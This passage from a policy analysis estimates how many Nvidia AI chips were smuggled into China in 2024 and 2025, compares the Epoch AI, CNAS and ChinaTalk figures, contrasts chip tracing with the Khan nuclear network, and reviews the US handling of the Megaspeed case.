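In the middle column, changing only the detection rate moves the total from 191,000 to 1.53 million H100e. Epoch AI's published interval for this side is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate alone can account for nearly all of its width. Megaspeed matters much less, since the central figure would fall by about 30 per cent if Nvidia did find every chip there.

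### The resale estimate and the blend

The second estimate adapts the CNAS vendor model. Epoch AI keeps the range of 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 but widens it to between 20 and 200 for 2025, when reporters published fewer vendor counts. It also keeps the range of about 200 to 12,000 chips per vendor per year. For April to July 2025, when the H20 was banned, it raises the upper limit to 40,000 because the *Financial Times* had reported on Gate of the Era's very large sales.

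CNAS drew one average sales figure for the whole market in each simulation run. This makes the range of estimates too wide, because a single extreme draw applies to every vendor. Drawing each vendor's sales independently makes the range too narrow, because high and low draws cancel out. As a compromise, Epoch AI lets vendors vary individually but adds a shared random factor that moves the whole market.

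Large sellers strongly affect this estimate. If sales follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of large values, half of the vendors sell fewer than about 1,600 chips a year, but the average is about 2,700. The model may also count some chips more than once because it adds up vendors' sales. A chip that a broker sells to a dealer, who then sells it to a user, could be counted twice.

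Epoch AI then scales its result up by about a fifth to cover the chips it assumes Chinese companies import without a dealer. This gives the resale estimate a median of about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Every smuggled chip must leave the lawful supply chain and reach someone in China, so the diversion and resale figures are two estimates of the same quantity. Epoch AI therefore averages them, giving more weight to diversion. Adding them could count the same chips twice. The combined median is 660,000, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

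That median is higher than the weighted average of the two methods' medians, which would be about 600,000 if diversion had 60 per cent of the weight. Epoch AI explains that averaging the simulated results, which include some very high values, pushes the median up and narrows the range. Suppose that each method had three equally likely answers: 200,000, 500,000 and 2 million. Each method's median would be 500,000. But pairing each answer from one method with each answer from the other gives nine averages, and their median is 1.1 million, because one very high answer is enough to pull up a pair's average. Only one of the nine averages is as high as 2 million, so extreme totals also become rarer.

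The narrower range is justified only to the extent that the errors in the two estimates are independent. Both use many of the same press reports, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### Comparing the three estimates

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated smuggling as part of a count of all the computing power available to China. Its simulation gave a median of 312,000 smuggled H100 equivalents (H100e) for 2025. The median had been 240,000 before the Supermicro charges became public, so a single case raised the estimate by 30 per cent. Epoch AI dates the estimate to April 2025 but probably means April 2026, since prosecutors announced the charges in March 2026.

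For 2024, ChinaTalk used the CNAS median of 140,000 chips and counted each chip as one H100 to reach a two-year total of 452,000. Epoch AI calculates that about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were older A100s, which reduces the CNAS figure to 103,000 H100 equivalents. With that figure, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000.

ChinaTalk's range for the two years, 193,500 to 1,345,000, runs from the sum of the yearly low ends to the sum of the yearly high ends. Adding the ends this way is right only if both years were unusually low or unusually high together, so the range is probably too wide.

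The table gives medians in thousands, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets, from Epoch AI's comparison. The two-year chip total under ChinaTalk is Epoch AI's attempt to combine the CNAS figure for 2024 with ChinaTalk's for 2025.

| Period and unit | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136 (17–772) | – | 169 (66–440) |
| 2025, chips | – | 216 (123–388) | 280 (110–751) |
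| Both years, chips | – | 378 (191–1,012) | 466 (211–1,086) |
| 2024, H100e | 103 (13–599) | – | 159 (64–419) |
| 2025, H100e | – | 312 (176–565) | 480 (189–1,289) |
| Both years, H100e | – | 452 (194–1,300) | 663 (294–1,593) |

Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is about 30 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips but 54 per cent higher in computing power, measured in H100 equivalents. The gap is wider in computing power because Epoch AI assumes that roughly half of the chips were from the newer Blackwell generation.

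The two units are easy to confuse. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate of "over 450,000 advanced AI chips" smuggled in 2024 and 2025. The figure, given without the original range, could be ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100e, which corresponds to about 378,000 actual chips, or a rounding of Epoch AI's 466,000 chips.

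### The same reports behind every estimate

The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, Epoch AI built its resale estimate on the CNAS model, and all three depend on a small number of newspaper investigations. If many of the 70 distributors reported by the *Journal* were offering the same stock, the CNAS estimate would fall, and so would the two that draw on it. Counting only the 25 distributors that the newspaper contacted would cut the simple vendor calculation for 2024 from 118,000 chips to 39,000.

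Epoch AI's list of diversion cases could also count some chips twice. Five of the 12 cases come from reporting on dealers and buyers in China, and some of the chips in those cases may have come from the large schemes on the same list. But these five cases add up to only about 9,000 H100e, or 3 per cent of the total.

ChinaTalk has one fairly independent check, though not on smuggling itself. A colleague estimated that Chinese companies would need about 2.8 million H100e to train and run their models, almost the same as ChinaTalk's count of the supply. But that count includes about a million H100e rented abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, so the smuggling figure could be wrong by several hundred thousand and the two totals could still roughly match.

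### Where the 25 per cent comes from

Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on research into how often authorities detect tax evasion (about 25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It expects a higher rate for chips than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. For example, a smuggler's invoices might reveal chips that nobody intercepted.

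That is a sensible reason not to use a drug-smuggling rate, but 25 per cent is still not a measurement. Nobody has inspected a random sample of chip buyers, the way a tax authority can audit a random sample of returns to find out how much its ordinary checks miss. Governments, server makers and reporters have mostly looked where they already had suspicions.

A single detection rate for all cases is also doubtful, since a $2.5 billion scheme is much harder to hide than a suitcase of graphics cards. Suppose investigators detect 60 per cent of the computing power in schemes as big as the two largest, and 10 per cent in smaller ones. In the simplified calculation, the big schemes would then account for about 215,000 H100e and the smaller ones for 240,000. The total of 455,000 is not far from Epoch AI's 530,000, but more than half of it would come from smaller schemes, which call for a different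 kind of enforcement.

Researchers could estimate the detection rate directly by recording the serial numbers of a few thousand restricted servers in China and calculating the share that match known diversion cases. The servers would need to be a fair sample, and server makers would have to help with the matching.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has not said how many chips have been diverted to China or shipped to Chinese shell companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, considers this the most important question in the December 2026 hearings. McGuire (2026) writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Huang "could not, or would not" answer it.

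### When a hidden case comes to light

A detection rate of 25 per cent implies that about 460,000 H100e of smuggled chips were still unreported in April 2026. That is four or five times what the simplified calculation assumes for the Supermicro scheme. In the autumn, The Information reported an allegation of about the right size, which makes it more plausible that so much smuggling could stay hidden.

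Grunewald recounts that two people who know Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, told The Information she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China through Chinese companies. The implied price of about $31,000 a chip is plausible. But the claim depends on two unnamed people, and it is unclear how many of the chips Megaspeed bought. Some may have been shipped in 2026, after the period Epoch AI covers. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

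If the report is true, it supports a low detection rate as of April. But a hidden case that comes to light also raises the share detected, so analysts should revise the rate whenever they add a large case. If these chips were part of the unreported 460,000, the total would stay at 612,000 and the detection rate would rise to about 56 per cent. Adding them to Epoch AI's list and dividing by 25 per cent again would add 768,000 H100e, even if all 240,000 were H100s, and more than double the simplified total. With the rate left unchanged, each new exposure would seem to reveal several times as much smuggling as it had uncovered.

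### A check from trade statistics

National trade statistics provide a check that doesn't rely on press reports or a detection rate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an Epoch AI analysis by Juniewicz, suggests that smuggling may explain the gap. An importer in China has less reason to hide the servers than an exporter in Malaysia, because selling them in China is legal.

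The $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 130,000 H100s at $25,000 each, or the equivalent of 200,000 in eight-chip B200 servers at about $325,000 each. That amount, from one country, is 20 to 30 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. Chips that left through Thailand or Vietnam would be additional.

Some of the gap has innocent explanations. Importing countries usually record where goods originated, and exporting countries record where they are going next. China may therefore record a Malaysian server that passes through Hong Kong as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia records it as an export to Hong Kong. The category also includes servers without restricted chips. The gap is consistent with a total in the hundreds of thousands, but it doesn't show whether Epoch AI's median or ChinaTalk's is more accurate.

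### The chips that open records name

The estimates are far larger than the number of chips that anyone can find by name in public documents. The university purchases and export shipments in C4ADS's *Covert Compute* (2026) and the six shipments that All Eyes on Wagner traced come to little over 600 chips at the manufacturer's price for an H100. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 750 times that number.

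The estimates could still be right despite the small number, because many chips travel under false descriptions. According to CNAS, some traders told reporters that they labelled shipments as tea or toys.

But the records do not support the estimates much either, because they would probably look similar whether smugglers had moved 100,000 chips or a million. Anyone who doubts the larger figures has to dispute the Supermicro indictment, the Megaspeed count and the assumed detection rate.

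## Why large numbers and ordinary sales channels make chips harder to trace

False labels explain only part of the gap between the number of smuggled chips identified in public records and the number analysts estimate. The way companies sell AI chips probably explains much of the rest. They sell millions a year to buyers in most of the world, and the chips often pass through several lawful owners. Specialised centrifuge parts have a far smaller lawful market, so an unusual sale is easier to notice.

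### How a chip reaches its user

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. It sells most of its data-centre chips to server makers such as Supermicro, Dell and Gigabyte, which install them in their own-brand machines. The largest customers deal directly with Nvidia or a server maker. Smaller customers buy from a distributor, which holds stock from several makers, or from a reseller, which may also assemble and install the system. The buyer may be a cloud company that rents the servers out, or a finance company that leases them.

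A chip can have three or four lawful owners before anyone uses it, and each often knows only its own supplier and customer. An investigator who wants the whole route needs records from every owner, and one missing record can hide the destination. For the Shanghai rack, Gigabyte could name its Malaysian customer, and a loan filing showed who later pledged the rack to a bank, but no public record covers the sale or sales in between.

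Lawful middlemen use the same routes as smugglers. International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner based in Illinois, serves Southeast Asian customers from a hub in Malaysia (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). In trade data, a server shipped from an American reseller to a Malaysian cloud company looks the same whether it stays in Malaysia or leaves for China a month later.

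Nvidia also gives some cloud companies the title of Cloud Partner, which Grunewald describes as a public stamp of approval. A server maker or lender might reasonably take it as a sign that Nvidia has checked the company. But Megaspeed held the title, and so did Aperia, the Singapore company whose chief executive denies running a smuggling operation.

Centrifuge parts usually pass through fewer intermediaries than AI chips. Only a few companies and governments run enrichment plants, so a firm that makes rotor tubes probably has few lawful customers. In the Netherlands, Khan learned the names of Urenco's suppliers, and his buyers approached them directly.

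The contrast is weaker for general industrial goods. Libya had also ordered a workshop, code-named 1001, to make more centrifuges itself. Albright and Hinderstein found that most of its machine tools and furnaces came from Europe, especially from or through Spain and Italy, and that some were not necessarily on the nuclear dual-use list. These would still have been good enough to make centrifuges, because the network supplied manufacturing instructions for almost every part. In a Spanish port, one of those machines would have looked like an ordinary industrial export.

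It is hard to work out what a buyer wants a machine tool for, whereas a server's use is obvious and the difficulty is working out where it will end up.

### The same product is lawful in most countries

A company in Germany or Japan can buy an H200 freely. Until November 2026, most companies in Malaysia or Singapore could too, provided their ultimate parent was not in China or another restricted country. Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports were therefore a reason to ask about its customers, but did not by themselves suggest an offence.

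The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has narrowed this gap by requiring licences for chip exports to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. Each application records the declared end user before the chips move, which should help officials. It will help reporters less because BIS does not normally publish applications.

Smugglers may also route chips through different countries. *AI chip smuggling into China*, an October 2023 study by Grunewald and Aird for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, named ten likely routes. Four of them are now among the five countries in the BIS rule. BIS did not add India, the Philippines or Taiwan, which were also on the list. C4ADS has since traced chips through India.

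Even an H200 in China may now be lawful, and a licensed chip looks the same as a smuggled one. The licences require the Chinese recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Federal Register.

### Smuggled orders among ordinary ones

Nvidia does not publish the number of AI chips it sells, but two rough methods give similar answers. Its revenue in the year to January 2025 was about $130 billion, which equals the price of about 5 million H100s at $25,000 each. This estimate is somewhat too high because the revenue includes gaming cards and network equipment. In 2023, Grunewald and Aird expected 200,000 chips to be about 4 per cent of the controlled chips made in 2025, which also implies a total of 5 million.

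Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips. If makers produced about 5 million that year, roughly one in 18 were smuggled. A reporter who picked sales at random would mostly find legitimate ones.

Smugglers can divide their purchases in two main ways. In the small-order method, many shell companies in several countries each buy a few servers from distributors. Ten eight-chip servers cost about $2 million, an ordinary purchase for a university or a young cloud company. Smugglers would need 1,250 such orders to obtain 100,000 chips. In the bulk method, a few cloud companies with some real customers buy thousands of chips at a time from Nvidia or a server maker and send a large share to China.

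Grunewald and Aird estimated what each method could deliver in 2025 if Chinese buyers made a serious effort.

| | Small orders | Bulk orders |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2025 (central estimate) | 1,500 | 14,000 |
| Range (95 per cent interval) | 10–190,000 | 900–210,000 |
| Computing power per dollar lost to the cost of smuggling | 20% | 3% |

Both central estimates now look too low, since Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is about 20 times the estimate for bulk orders. The prediction that bulk orders would matter more than small ones has held up better. The alleged Supermicro scheme and the missing Megaspeed chips dominate Epoch AI's list of cases, although the list probably understates small orders because they are harder to find.

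Grunewald and Aird expected sellers to vet bulk buyers more strictly. Yet in most of the cases that Grunewald reviewed three years later, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than it had a clear use for. That mismatch is probably the best warning sign in a bulk order, but it is of little use for small orders, because almost any company could claim to need ten servers.

Buyers can also hide chips inside larger purchases. An analyst who looked only at the titles and totals of the university contracts that C4ADS studied would have missed many of the chips in them.

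### Weight as an obstacle to smuggling

According to Quartz, Jensen Huang has argued that diversion would be hard to hide because the servers weigh "nearly two tons" and are easy to track. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told lawmakers it was "a fact" that diversion was happening.

The two-ton figure is for a full rack of 72 chips. An eight-chip B200 server weighs about 150 kilograms in its packaging, and two people can move it with a trolley. Both weigh about 20 kilograms per chip, so choosing the smaller machine doesn't reduce the freight weight, but it lets smugglers split the load.

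Even a very large smuggling scheme involves little weight by air freight standards. If the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers was about 10,000 machines, they would weigh 1,500 tonnes, or roughly 15 loads for a large cargo aircraft. Hong Kong's airport handles more than 4 million tonnes a year.

### What each seller has to check

C4ADS notes that US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules require exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, and that recent guidance lists warning signs for sales to resellers and distributors. It finds that enforcement is weak and wants stricter checks on intermediaries.

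A seller's liability depends largely on what it knew, or had strong reason to suspect, when it made the sale. A distributor that sells 20 servers to a Malaysian company, sees a plausible data-centre contract and hears nothing more has probably met its obligations. If the company sells the servers to a broker six months later, the distributor may never find out. The broker may then resell them illegally, and has no reason to report the sale.

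The November 2026 rule strengthens these duties for data centres that serve Chinese customers. Chip exporters and data-centre operators must now check whether anyone in China or another restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Morrison Foerster says the new control also applies to later re-exports and to transfers within a country, even when the current holder had no part in the original sale. An operator that bought chips for local customers could need a licence before transferring them for a large Chinese customer. But the control depends on the "knowledge" of whoever makes the transfer.

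Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, a government receiving equipment made specially for enrichment itself gives assurances about peaceful use and about passing the equipment on. Covert buyers avoided those promises by lying about the goods or ordering goods that were not listed. A government that breaks such a promise cannot escape the consequences by closing, as a shell company can.

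### Few diverters among many buyers

Suppose an investigator has a test for spotting companies that divert chips, perhaps a combination of a recent incorporation date, a tiny office and a very large first order. The test catches 80 per cent of diverters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest firms. These figures are invented, because nobody has measured how well any such test works.

The test's results depend heavily on the base rate, the share of diverters among all the firms examined. The table shows results from the same test for two groups that each contain 100 diverters.

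| Invented example | 100 diverters among 10,000 firms | 100 diverters among 1,000 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Diverters flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Honest firms flagged | 495 | 45 |
| All firms flagged | 575 | 125 |
| Share of flags that are right | 14% | 64% |

In the larger group, six out of seven accusations would be false, even though the test correctly clears 95 per cent of honest firms. That group has the same number of diverters but 9,000 more honest firms, which produce 450 more false alarms.

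The smaller group is more like the one C4ADS examined in its Pakistani study, which started from buyers that governments had already named. Most of those buyers' suppliers were probably innocent, but the share of guilty ones must have been far higher than among all exporters of valves and pumps.

Chip investigators can reduce false alarms with a second test. If it is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, both tests will flag 64 of the 100 diverters and about 25 honest firms in the larger group, so 72 per cent of the firms flagged twice will be diverters. Investigators who require both flags will miss the other 36 diverters.

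The mistakes are probably related, though, because an honest start-up that fails one test of this kind may well fail them all. If the second test flagged half of the honest firms that the first had flagged, only 21 per cent of the remaining flags would be right. A useful second test has to look for something an honest start-up would not show, such as servers missing from a declared site or a serial number that turns up in China.

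False alarms also hurt honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, told Martin that the new licensing rule affects honest Malaysian customers who have already passed background checks, and risks "vilifying an entire region". He sells servers there, so he has an interest in lighter rules. But the invented example shows how a reasonable screen could still burden several honest firms for each smuggler it finds.

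Investigators can reduce the number of firms by looking only at the largest buyers. That might leave a few dozen companies, few enough to check one by one. If bulk orders dominate, this would cover most of the computing power, but it would miss anyone who buys ten servers at a time.

### A threshold against a stock

Failing to detect a few thousand centrifuges could be far more serious than failing to detect a few thousand chips. Libya ordered a plant of 10,000 centrifuges, and a tenth of them could have produced about 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, roughly the amount that the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. A few thousand centrifuges could give a country several enriched-uranium bombs within a few years, so missing a single procurement network may determine whether the country gets them.

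Smuggled chips add to a stock that China already has. The alleged diversions on Epoch AI's list equal about a quarter of the computing power that China obtained through legal imports or domestic production, which implies a lawful stock of roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents. The $120 million order for 2,400 H100s, one of the larger deals that reporters have described, would have added 0.2 per cent to that stock.

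Smuggled chip orders matter for their combined effect. In The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*, Grunewald estimated that smuggled chips supplied between a tenth and a half of China's capacity for training AI models in 2024. Anywhere in that range, stopping half of the smuggling would be a real gain even though many chips would remain in place, whereas stopping half of a centrifuge programme might only delay the first bomb.

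A partial delivery is also worth more to a chip buyer than to a buyer of centrifuge parts. By December 2003 Libya had received a large number of P2 parts, but not enough to assemble complete machines. Albright and Hinderstein report that no maraging steel rotor tubes or bellows (the flexible joints between sections of a rotor) had arrived under the main order. Blocking the rotors was enough to keep Libya from having the plant, whatever other parts got through. An eight-chip server, by contrast, is useful as soon as it arrives, even if the next hundred servers never do.

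Khan's customers could also gain the ability to make centrifuges themselves. Workshop 1001 would have let Libya replace its centrifuges or add more, and Iran learned to build its own from Pakistani designs and samples. A Chinese company that wants more Nvidia chips has to buy again, because it cannot copy a smuggled one without a very advanced factory and machines that are themselves under export controls.

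AI has some thresholds too. Training a leading model takes a large number of chips working together. Grunewald and Aird wrote in 2023 that a leading lab had tens of thousands of chips, and leading labs have since built much larger clusters. A smuggler who supplied a single lab with enough chips for one training run might therefore matter more than those chips' share of the national stock suggests. But a military laboratory may need only a few servers to run a model that someone else has trained, and no realistic level of enforcement would keep those out.

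### What makes chips easier to trace

Chip investigators have an easier task than nuclear investigators in some respects, mainly because so few companies make the chips. The table lists the main advantages and their limits.

| Feature | How it helps | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant designer | Nvidia knows the first buyer of most advanced AI chips | Its sales records may end with a server maker |
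| Few server makers | A handful of companies could match most machines to customers | Outsiders depend on their cooperation |
| Serial numbers | They identify a machine and show which ones are missing | Reporters rarely have them, and owners can swap chips between machines |
| Heavy power demand | It exposes buyers with more servers than they could run | Smaller sites escape notice |
| Open resale in China | Dealers advertise, and borrowers list servers in loan filings | Dealers exaggerate, and the filings may contain errors |
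| Short product life | Buyers need new chips every few years, so smugglers have to keep buying | Chips may be out of date before a case reaches court |

The frequent release of new chips has no close nuclear equivalent. Iran was still running thousands of centrifuges based on Khan's first model decades after it obtained the design. Nvidia brings out a new generation every year or two, and a company that wants to keep up has to find a seller, a route and a payment method each time. Each purchase gives investigators another chance to trace the chips, although smugglers also learn from their mistakes.

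Large numbers can even help officials estimate the total. If they had a complete list of exported servers, picked 1,000 at random and found 50 missing, they could say with about 95 per cent confidence that between 3.6 and 6.4 per cent of all the servers on the list were missing. The upper bound of that range is less than twice the lower bound, whereas the upper bound of Epoch AI's interval is more than five times its lower bound. A few dozen shipments of centrifuge parts would be too few for this kind of estimate.

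The list does not exist. In 2023, Grunewald and Aird recommended creating one, a registry where exporters would report sales of advanced chips and BIS would add later changes of owner. They also suggested using it for random inspections. Inspectors would have to visit hundreds of sites to see 1,000 randomly chosen servers. They could save money by checking 20 servers at each of 50 sites, but the result would be less precise, because diverted servers probably come from a few customers and a small sample of sites could easily miss them.

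Software could do some of this work remotely. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence program can check the identity and location of GPUs. It was optional for data-centre operators when Nvidia introduced it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. Martin reports that Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require AI cloud companies outside the US to run the program. Nvidia also said it was already monitoring more than 100,000 GPUs, about 2 per cent of a year's output if output is near 5 million.

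The requirement should make it harder for a cloud company to send installed servers to China unnoticed. It would do much less to stop a shell company that buys from a distributor and never switches the machines on before they leave. The Chip Security Act, which would put location checks into law, was still moving through Congress in April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

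### Following people instead of goods

Some researchers would say the number of chips matters less than this suggests, because investigators trace networks of people and companies. *Technology, Materials, and Knowledge Transfer in Nuclear Proliferation Networks*, a white paper in the University of Sydney's repository, studies the procurement networks of Pakistan, Iran and North Korea this way, comparing the people in each network, the links between them and the places where they operated.

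Libya ordered about a million parts from the Khan network, more than Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of smuggled chips. Investigators did not need to trace every part, because only about 50 people, by Albright's estimate, were actively involved in the network.

Reporters have also followed people in the chip trade. Reuters used corporate records to connect the Shanghai loan filings to Alice Huang's relatives, and no search for chips in transit had led to that computing centre. If a few organisers handle most of the smuggled chips, as Epoch AI's list suggests, following those organisers is a better use of time than reading millions of customs entries.

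This approach also works for rented chips, which never cross the Chinese border. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Investigators can find a rental arrangement through contracts, lenders and ownership records, but shipment records show only that a server arrived in Malaysia and stayed there.

The organisers of chip smuggling are easier to replace than those of Khan's network. Very few people could offer a complete centrifuge plant, so losing Khan and Tahir did lasting damage to the business. A chip smuggler needs money, a company that a distributor will accept and someone to handle the freight. If prosecutors shut down the largest scheme, others could take over its customers, and investigators would have to start again with people they did not know.

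Investigators who follow people also need a first suspect. Khan was a known suspect from 1979, whereas Megaspeed was almost certainly dormant the year before it began importing chips. The number of chips matters much less once investigators have a name, but they still face the base-rate problem when choosing which of several thousand buyers to examine.

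## What happens after an exposure

Publishing a suspect's name can bring in officials who have the power to search and prosecute. It can also warn the suspect, or change nothing. Governments rarely reveal what they already knew, so it is often hard to tell what a publication achieved. In most of the recent nuclear cases with comparable dates, American officials had begun to act before the researchers published. American officials had also been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, well before the main press reports, but they took their main public step against the company only in November 2026, during a spying scandal.

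### Researchers and governments in the nuclear cases

The table compares the dates for six nuclear and missile cases.

| Suspects | Who published | What the government did | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.Q. Khan | ZDF, 1979 | Dutch criminal investigation | The broadcast |
| Subordinate of China Precision Machinery | Wisconsin Project, 2009 | US Treasury sanctions | The research |
| Ma Xiaohong | C4ADS and the Asan Institute, September 2016 | Sealed US complaint in August 2016, sanctions in September | The complaint |
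| Kepler, Pegasus and NESTACC | C4ADS, March 2020 | Entity List | Same day |
| 46 Pakistani importers | C4ADS, 2020 | Entity List, at least six companies | The six listings |
| 50 leads from machine learning | C4ADS and NTI, 2021 | Entity List, at least four companies | The four listings |

ZDF's broadcast is the exposure most likely to have had an effect, but it did little to stop Khan, whose network began selling to Iran eight years later.

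Prosecutors announced the charges against Ma within days of the C4ADS report, but a judge had signed the sealed complaint weeks before the report came out. The report may have hastened the announcement. The research behind it could have started the case only if the researchers had passed on their findings privately beforehand.

When BIS lists a company that researchers had already identified, the listing is good evidence that their method works but weak evidence that publication matters. Most of the 46 importers were still unlisted when C4ADS published its findings.

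Adding a company to the Entity List has limited effects. The list restricts goods subject to US rules, so a Chinese supplier can often keep selling its own products to a listed buyer. The owners of a listed company can also continue under a new name, as the people behind Pegasus apparently did, first with Odyssey and then with Taantu.

More recently, in April 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned five Iranian companies and one individual. It accused one of the companies, Atbin Ista Technical and Engineering, of helping Iran's centrifuge maker, TESA, buy parts from foreign suppliers. Researchers would normally look up the company's suppliers next, as C4ADS did for Pakistan. But Iran does not release its import records, and Chinese records identify an Iranian customer only by country, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether Atbin Ista stopped buying or another company took over.

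### Megaspeed before and after the spying allegations

Commerce opened its Megaspeed investigation after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity, according to its joint statement with the Department of Justice on 16 November 2026. The table lists the official steps beside the main press reports.

| Date | Press report | Step by officials or Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | Commerce opens its investigation |
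| May 2025 | – | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | – | Nvidia blocks sales, by the government's account; US agents and Singaporean police visit Megaspeed |
| September 2025 | – | Singapore asks the US for help |
| October 2025 | New York Times on Megaspeed's near-empty offices | – |
| Later in 2025 | – | Commerce pauses its work and the Justice Department takes over |
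| December 2025 | Bloomberg on the missing chips | Nvidia says it has found the hardware |
| 29 October 2026 | New York Times on an alleged Chinese spy operation aimed at Jensen Huang | – |
| 9 November 2026 | New York Times on the halted Commerce investigation | – |
| 16 November 2026 | – | Joint statement |
| 23 November 2026 | – | BIS puts Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List |

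The press reports of 2025 had some effect. Bloomberg's comparison of imports with installed chips may have led Nvidia to search more warehouses for the missing chips and to disclose that it had. But the reports led to no publicly known official action. The joint statement lists nothing between the Justice Department's takeover and November 2026.

On 29 October 2026, the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials saw Jensen Huang as the target of a Chinese operation involving Alice Huang. He has acknowledged an affair with her but says he never gave her confidential information and did not believe she was a spy. China has called the spying claims smears. Nvidia's board opened an investigation, and Jensen Huang briefly gave up his post. BIS listed Megaspeed 25 days after the story, on the day Nvidia reinstated him (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*).

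Much of the trade evidence against Megaspeed had been public for 11 months by then, so the scandal probably did more than the chip tracing to bring about the listing. President Trump seemed to accept that there had been a delay. When asked about Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, he replied, "He might have delayed it," according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a chronology compiled from press reports and official documents.

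Still, figures from the tracing gave Congress much more reason to connect a scandal about a chief executive's private life with export controls. In a letter of 11 November published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators asked the Commerce Department, the State Department and the White House to preserve their records. They wrote that Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024.

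### Why Commerce stopped investigating

*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the Commerce agents in August 2025. Teter wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official told the *Times* that Kessler told them to handle the case strictly by the book. Some officials still feared that the contact could taint the investigation. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause it.

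The transfer does not by itself show that anyone obstructed the case. Prosecutors can seek prison sentences, and they often ask other agencies to stand back so that the investigations do not interfere with each other. However, BIS's rules let it list a company that poses a significant risk without having to prove a crime, so it did not have to wait for the prosecutors unless they had asked it to avoid alerting Megaspeed. The company already knew it was under investigation because agents had questioned its chief executive in June.

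According to the joint statement, which praised Lutnick's department, prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations of alleged chip smuggling since Trump returned to office. The statement also put the rise in export-control penalties at eighteen-fold compared with the previous administration. But that increase covers all export-control cases, not just those about chips, and a few large settlements can account for most of such a total. As of early December, prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed.

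Former Commerce officials give a very different account. In November, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reported their complaints of "chaos", "micromanaging" and failure to act on evidence. In early December, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported that dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China had almost stopped in 2025, according to passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). One former official said that "cases died inside Commerce". Investigators grew so frustrated with interference from Lutnick and others that they began passing cases to the FBI.

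The department had already denied similar criticism after the *Times* report on Megaspeed, when a spokesperson said it had been "aggressively enforcing its rules" and had acted "strictly by the book".

Both accounts could be partly true. The six charged investigations might have begun before 2025, or agents might have taken them to the FBI after they stalled. Case files would help settle this, because they should record when agents asked for approval, who refused it and why.

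### Singapore's complaint

Singapore's investigators needed American evidence because they would have to show where a server went to prove that its declared destination was false. Singapore asked for help in September 2025, according to Public Trust Tracker, and says it received only "limited information or assistance".

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs made the complaint public on 12 November 2026. The country's digital minister, Josephine Teo, was in Washington that day and the next, and the two governments agreed to continue talking (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*). After the US listing, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore was working with the US on chip export enforcement while its own investigation continued (Wong, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

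By Albright's account, Swiss prosecutors had the same problem when they investigated the Khan network. In both cases the US asked other governments to act against smugglers while apparently withholding evidence those governments needed. The US may have had good reasons, such as protecting sources or its own criminal case.

### Outside pressure on the Justice Department

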